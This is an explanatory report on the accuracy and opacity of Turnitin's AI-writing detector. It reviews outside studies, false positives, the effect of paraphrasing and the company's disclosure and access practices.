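Turnitin's own data suggests that high AI-writing scores are no longer rare. Turnitin (2026) reported that an average of 14.8% of English papers scored 80% or more between October 2025 and February 2026, compared with 3.3% between April and August 2023. In July, Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) put the figure at 19.4% for US higher education, about double the rate in the UK and Australia.

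Different versions of the detector produced the two figures in the first comparison, so they aren't directly comparable. The 2023 figure comes from the launch model, which caught only about half of paraphrased AI documents and even fewer by GPT-4. The later figure comes from what Turnitin called its latest version, and the University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) dates an accuracy update to 14 October 2025. A better detector would report more AI writing even if students used AI no more than before. The two periods also fall in different parts of the academic year.

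Still, the detector probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If every AI-written paper in 2023 came from GPT-4 and the detector caught only 40% of them, correcting for the missed papers would raise 3.3% to about 8%, well below 14.8%. This is only a rough check, because the 40% is for scores of at least 20%, and the launch model may have given even fewer GPT-4 papers scores above 80%.

If about 15% of papers are AI-written, AIW-2's figures imply that about 3% of flags are wrong. But that's an average over thousands of institutions, and the share could be much higher in a single seminar where students draft their essays by hand and type them up than in a large online course.

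## What have outsiders been able to check, and why is the detector called opaque?

Outsiders can't inspect Turnitin's model, but anyone with access to the software can submit papers whose origin they know and count its mistakes. Turnitin says its white paper shows high accuracy on AI-generated and AI-paraphrased text "through independent validation", and it cites three outside studies in its favour. All three tested AIW-1, the launch model, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

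### The three studies Turnitin cites

Weber-Wulff and colleagues ran 54 documents through 14 detectors in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (2023). Nine researchers each supplied six documents: one they wrote in English, one they wrote in another language and machine-translated, two written by ChatGPT, one written by ChatGPT that they edited by hand, and one written by ChatGPT that they reworded with a paraphrasing tool. They kept the human-written texts off the internet so that no LLM could have trained on them.

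The researchers counted a ChatGPT document as detected if Turnitin scored it at least 60% AI. Instructors now see any score of 20% or higher, so the last column of this table applies that cutoff to the study's published results.

| Type of document | Documents | Scored 60% or more | Scored 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, in English | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Human, machine-translated | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, unaltered | 18 | 18 | 18 |
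| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| ChatGPT, reworded by a tool | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Turnitin missed 10 of the 36 ChatGPT documents by the researchers' count, but only four at the 20% cutoff. The lower scores on hand-edited documents may also be partly right, since a person had changed some of the sentences.

Turnitin ranked first of the 14 tools under every scoring method, with an accuracy of 76% to 81%, and made no false accusations, as the company emphasises. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the tools they tested "should not be used in academic settings". That conclusion covers all 14, including one that flagged half the human documents and one that detected no ChatGPT text, so the poor averages are weak evidence about Turnitin. But the researchers also objected that a detector gives an accused student no evidence to check or dispute. This objection applies equally to Turnitin,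 even with a low false positive rate.

Turnitin had approached the researchers and offered them a login, so it knew about the test. The researchers warned that Turnitin's results might therefore not be comparable with those of the free tools.

Walters (2023) compared 16 detectors on 126 essays: 42 by GPT-3.5, 42 by GPT-4 and 42 by students in first-year composition courses. Turnitin was one of three tools with high accuracy on all three groups. In Turnitin's own test, however, its AIW-1 model caught under 40% of GPT-4 documents. Different prompts may explain much of the gap. If so, instructors can learn little from recall on a few dozen essays about how often Turnitin would catch essays generated with other prompts.

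The third study, *The great detectives* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2024), used 50 articles on medical rehabilitation from leading journals. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write a new introduction, discussion and conclusion for each article, then ran those sections through a paraphrasing tool. In August 2023, Turnitin flagged 94% of the GPT-3.5 versions, 30% of the paraphrased ones and none of the originals.

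Liu and colleagues also asked two professors to sort the originals from the paraphrased versions. The professors caught 96% and 100% of the paraphrased articles, far more than Turnitin, but each wrongly flagged 12% of the originals. An instructor who relies on instinct instead of the software could therefore accuse more innocent students.

Together, Weber-Wulff's and Liu's studies had 68 human documents and no false positives. That is reassuring, but the sample is too small to confirm Turnitin's target of a false positive rate under 1%. A detector that wrongly flagged 4% of human writing would have about a 6% chance of getting all 68 right. None of the three studies supports Turnitin's claim that its accuracy on paraphrased text has been independently validated. Walters didn't test paraphrased text, and the other two found that paraphrasing hurt detection badly. AIW-2's extra training may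 have fixed some of this, but these studies can't show whether it did.

### Other tests

Researchers and journalists have run several smaller tests, with mixed results. *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Text in Higher Education* (2024) used 22 ChatGPT submissions with prompts designed to make detection harder. Turnitin found at least some AI writing in 91% of them, but that figure doesn't show how much of each submission it detected.

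Another study used text from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions against use of AI text detection tools in higher education*, Turnitin's accuracy was 50% on unaltered AI text and 7.9% after the researchers altered it. Turnitin flagged no human writing. Copyleaks did better on the AI text, with 73.9% and 58.7%, but wrongly flagged half the human samples. All the false positive rates in the study are multiples of 10%, which suggests there may have been only about ten human samples. Still, the results illustrate the trade-off Turnitin says it has chosen, which is to miss more AI text in order to wrongly flag less human writing.

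Temple University also compared Turnitin with four rivals, using the same human, AI and mixed samples. Its *Addendum to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Turnitin’s AI Writing Indicator Model* judged the rivals "seemingly less reliable", and none classified all the human samples as human.

Turnitin's detector can wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated. *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That's a Big Problem For Teachers*, a Washington Post article, describes the newspaper's 2023 test, in which the detector flagged an original essay by Lucy Goetz, a student at Concord High School. One case isn't enough to estimate how often such false positives happen.

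Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University who also founded an AI company, ran the most informative recent test. As reported in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), he gave Turnitin 81 essays, ranging from entirely human-written to entirely generated by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, and every essay it flagged did contain LLM text. But it consistently got the proportion wrong, often scoring essays too high if 15% to 40% of their words were AI-generated and too low if the true share was 70% to 100%.

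Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Turnitin hides scores below 20%, so an essay that is 15% AI can get a visible number only if the detector overestimates it. For an essay that is 100% AI, any error has to be an underestimate. The scale can't explain the errors around 40% or 70%, where the score can be too high or too low. The study also came out before the October 2026 redesign, which was meant to help with mixed papers.

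Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that papers with more AI writing did get higher scores, and that a small set of artificially mixed essays might not resemble real submissions. Both points are fair, but the first supports using the percentage only as a rough ranking. An instructor who allows AI for up to a third of an essay would need the percentage itself to be accurate.

The asterisk makes this kind of test harder to run. If Turnitin gives a fully AI-generated paper an asterisk, it has missed almost all of the AI text, but the researcher has no number to record. Leaving out such papers makes the detector look better than it is, while counting them as 0% slightly exaggerates the error.

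Very few tests use the LLMs that students have now. *Evaluating AI Detectors on AI-Generated and Human-Written Academic Texts*, a student project at a Swiss university of applied sciences, ran papers by Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT-5.5 through Turnitin and three rivals. But it used one paper from each LLM and one by a student, far too few to estimate an error rate.

### Large studies that left Turnitin out

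Three larger studies tested other detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used Pangram and GPTZero, two of Turnitin's competitors, on 642 abstracts of published papers and on AI rewrites of those abstracts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme and repeated the main analysis with Pangram. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing.

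Their error rates shouldn't be applied to Turnitin, because detectors differ widely. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates in Park's study ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered those from others. The two commercial products in Karr's study also disagreed. Pangram flagged 80% of recent abstracts that an LLM had polished, while GPTZero flagged 49%.

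This leaves little independent evidence on second-language writing in particular. Turnitin's own test found no significant difference between native and second-language writers, but Park and colleagues didn't run Turnitin, so they couldn't confirm or challenge that result. The nine machine-translated documents in Weber-Wulff's study are a poor substitute for second-language writing because a translation program produced their English.

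Limited access is one probable reason for the gap. Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its API, which lets a program submit texts automatically, and Isley and colleagues thank GPTZero for free use of its API. Park and colleagues chose detectors that anyone could run. Turnitin sells its detector to institutions, so a researcher usually needs a subscribing university or the company's help to test it.

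### Vanderbilt switches it off

Vanderbilt University made an early and influential complaint about the detector's opacity in August 2023, when it explained why it was switching the detector off. It objected that Turnitin had introduced the feature with less than a day's notice and no way to disable it. It also said Turnitin had revealed little about how the detector worked, except that it looked for patterns common in AI writing. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022 and calculated that a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

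Turnitin deliberately launched the detector without an off switch. Before the launch, the company told customers in *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023) that adding one would delay the release, and that many of them wanted the detector quickly. Administrators can now disable the detector. Turnitin's 2024 white paper answered part of the complaint about how the detector works by describing the segments, the averaging and the threshold, but it didn't identify the patterns that make the model give a segment a high score.

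People now use "opaque" for several different problems, and Turnitin's replies work better for some than for others.

### What Turnitin keeps secret

Turnitin doesn't publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its scores), the threshold for labelling a sentence AI, or its test documents. It argues mainly that students and toolmakers could use the information to evade detection. It gives this reason for not naming the paraphrasing and bypasser tools it trains on.

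This argument is strong for the weights. Anyone with a copy of the model could try thousands of rewrites in private and keep whichever ones passed. The threshold is less sensitive. Turnitin doesn't show sentence scores, so a student gains little from learning that the cutoff is, say, 0.6. Many of the test documents are presumably student papers, and privacy is a good reason not to post them online, but Turnitin could still let an independent auditor use them under a confidentiality agreement.

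The evasion argument doesn't justify withholding overall error rates. If Turnitin announced that its current English model caught 85% of AI-generated papers and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones, a student would learn nothing about how to beat it. The argument is stronger for separate recall figures for each LLM, because a student could choose the LLM with the lowest recall. But Turnitin published such figures for AIW-2 in 2024, while AIW-2 was still its current model.

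No white paper appears to cover the 2026 models, so a university deciding whether to renew its licence has to rely on error rates measured on a model it can no longer use.

### Who can run it

Students can't freely check their own papers with Turnitin's detector, and researchers can't freely test it on large collections. The argument that open access would make evasion easier is strongest for students. With unlimited access, a student could generate an essay, then keep rewording the highlighted sentences and rechecking until the highlights disappeared. But the restriction also hurts honest students, because they can't find out in advance whether their natural style sets off the detector.

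The argument is weaker for researchers. Turnitin could approve their projects, limit how many papers they submit and keep records of them. It offered Weber-Wulff's team a login within weeks of the launch, so it is able to give researchers access. But when the company decides who gets access, it can choose studies likely to suit it. A standing programme with published rules would reduce that problem without opening the detector to everyone.

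### A score without reasons

The AI report highlights sentences but doesn't explain why the model flagged them, and there is no matching source to check. *How useful are AI text detection tools*, a guide on the website of the European Network for Academic Integrity, says that even a completely correct result from an AI detector gives "an answer, but no evidence".

Turnitin replies that a neural network combines a huge number of learned patterns, so it may be impossible to reduce a prediction to a readable list of reasons. This is a real limitation of the technology, and a list might not help much anyway. Weber-Wulff and colleagues liked GLTR, a tool that colours each word according to how predictable it is, but they pointed out that predictable wording doesn't prove AI authorship, since the text may just say nothing new. If Turnitin's report listed predictable wording as a reason, an innocent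 student would find the result no easier to rebut.

Turnitin could give instructors other useful information without explaining the network. It could show the score of each highlighted sentence, so instructors could see how many barely passed the threshold. It could also report how often human-written papers in its tests scored over 20%, over 50% and over 80%. An instructor could then judge how unusual a score would be for an innocent student.

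Turnitin's other reply is about how instructors should use the score. Johnston told Times Higher Education that detection "should serve as a kick-off to a conversation" between teachers and students. That is good advice, and a student can bring drafts, notes and a document's version history to that conversation. But the advice doesn't help an instructor decide how much weight to give the score if the student has no drafts and denies using AI.

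Universities can also ignore the advice. *AI-detectie is niet waterdicht, toch bloeit de sector*, a Dutch-language article about the detection industry, describes how Adelphi University in New York accused a student, Orion Newby, of cheating after Turnitin scored his text as 100% AI. Newby ran it through other detectors and got 0%. According to the article, a court ruled in his favour because Adelphi had not followed its own disciplinary procedure or given him a fair chance to appeal, so the ruling didn't settle whether Turnitin's score was right. The 0% scores don't settle it either, because other detectors can miss AI text.

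### The same paper, a different score

Turnitin doesn't re-score old papers after an update, so resubmitting one can complicate a misconduct case. Suppose a student gets 45% in September 2026 and appeals in November. If the university resubmits the essay, the redesigned English model will score it. A result of 10% would appear as an asterisk and might clear the student, but it could also mean that the new model missed AI text the old one had caught. A second score of 45% would somewhat strengthen the evidence, although two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes.

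Weber-Wulff and colleagues got different values from detection tools when they resubmitted some documents during their 2023 study. They didn't test this systematically or say whether Turnitin was among the tools that varied. They suggested that such inconsistency is another strong reason not to base an accusation on a detector alone.

Leaving old scores in place is a sensible default, because automatic re-scoring could flag essays that a university had marked years earlier or change the evidence during a misconduct hearing. But Turnitin could leave those scores alone and still keep old models available. If each report listed the model version and universities could rerun that version during an appeal, they could check whether the original score was reproducible and compare it with the current model's.

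Frequent updates also limit the value of outside research. Weber-Wulff's team tested Turnitin between 14 and 20 April 2023. The company had revised the detector by the end of May, before the study appeared in a journal later that year.
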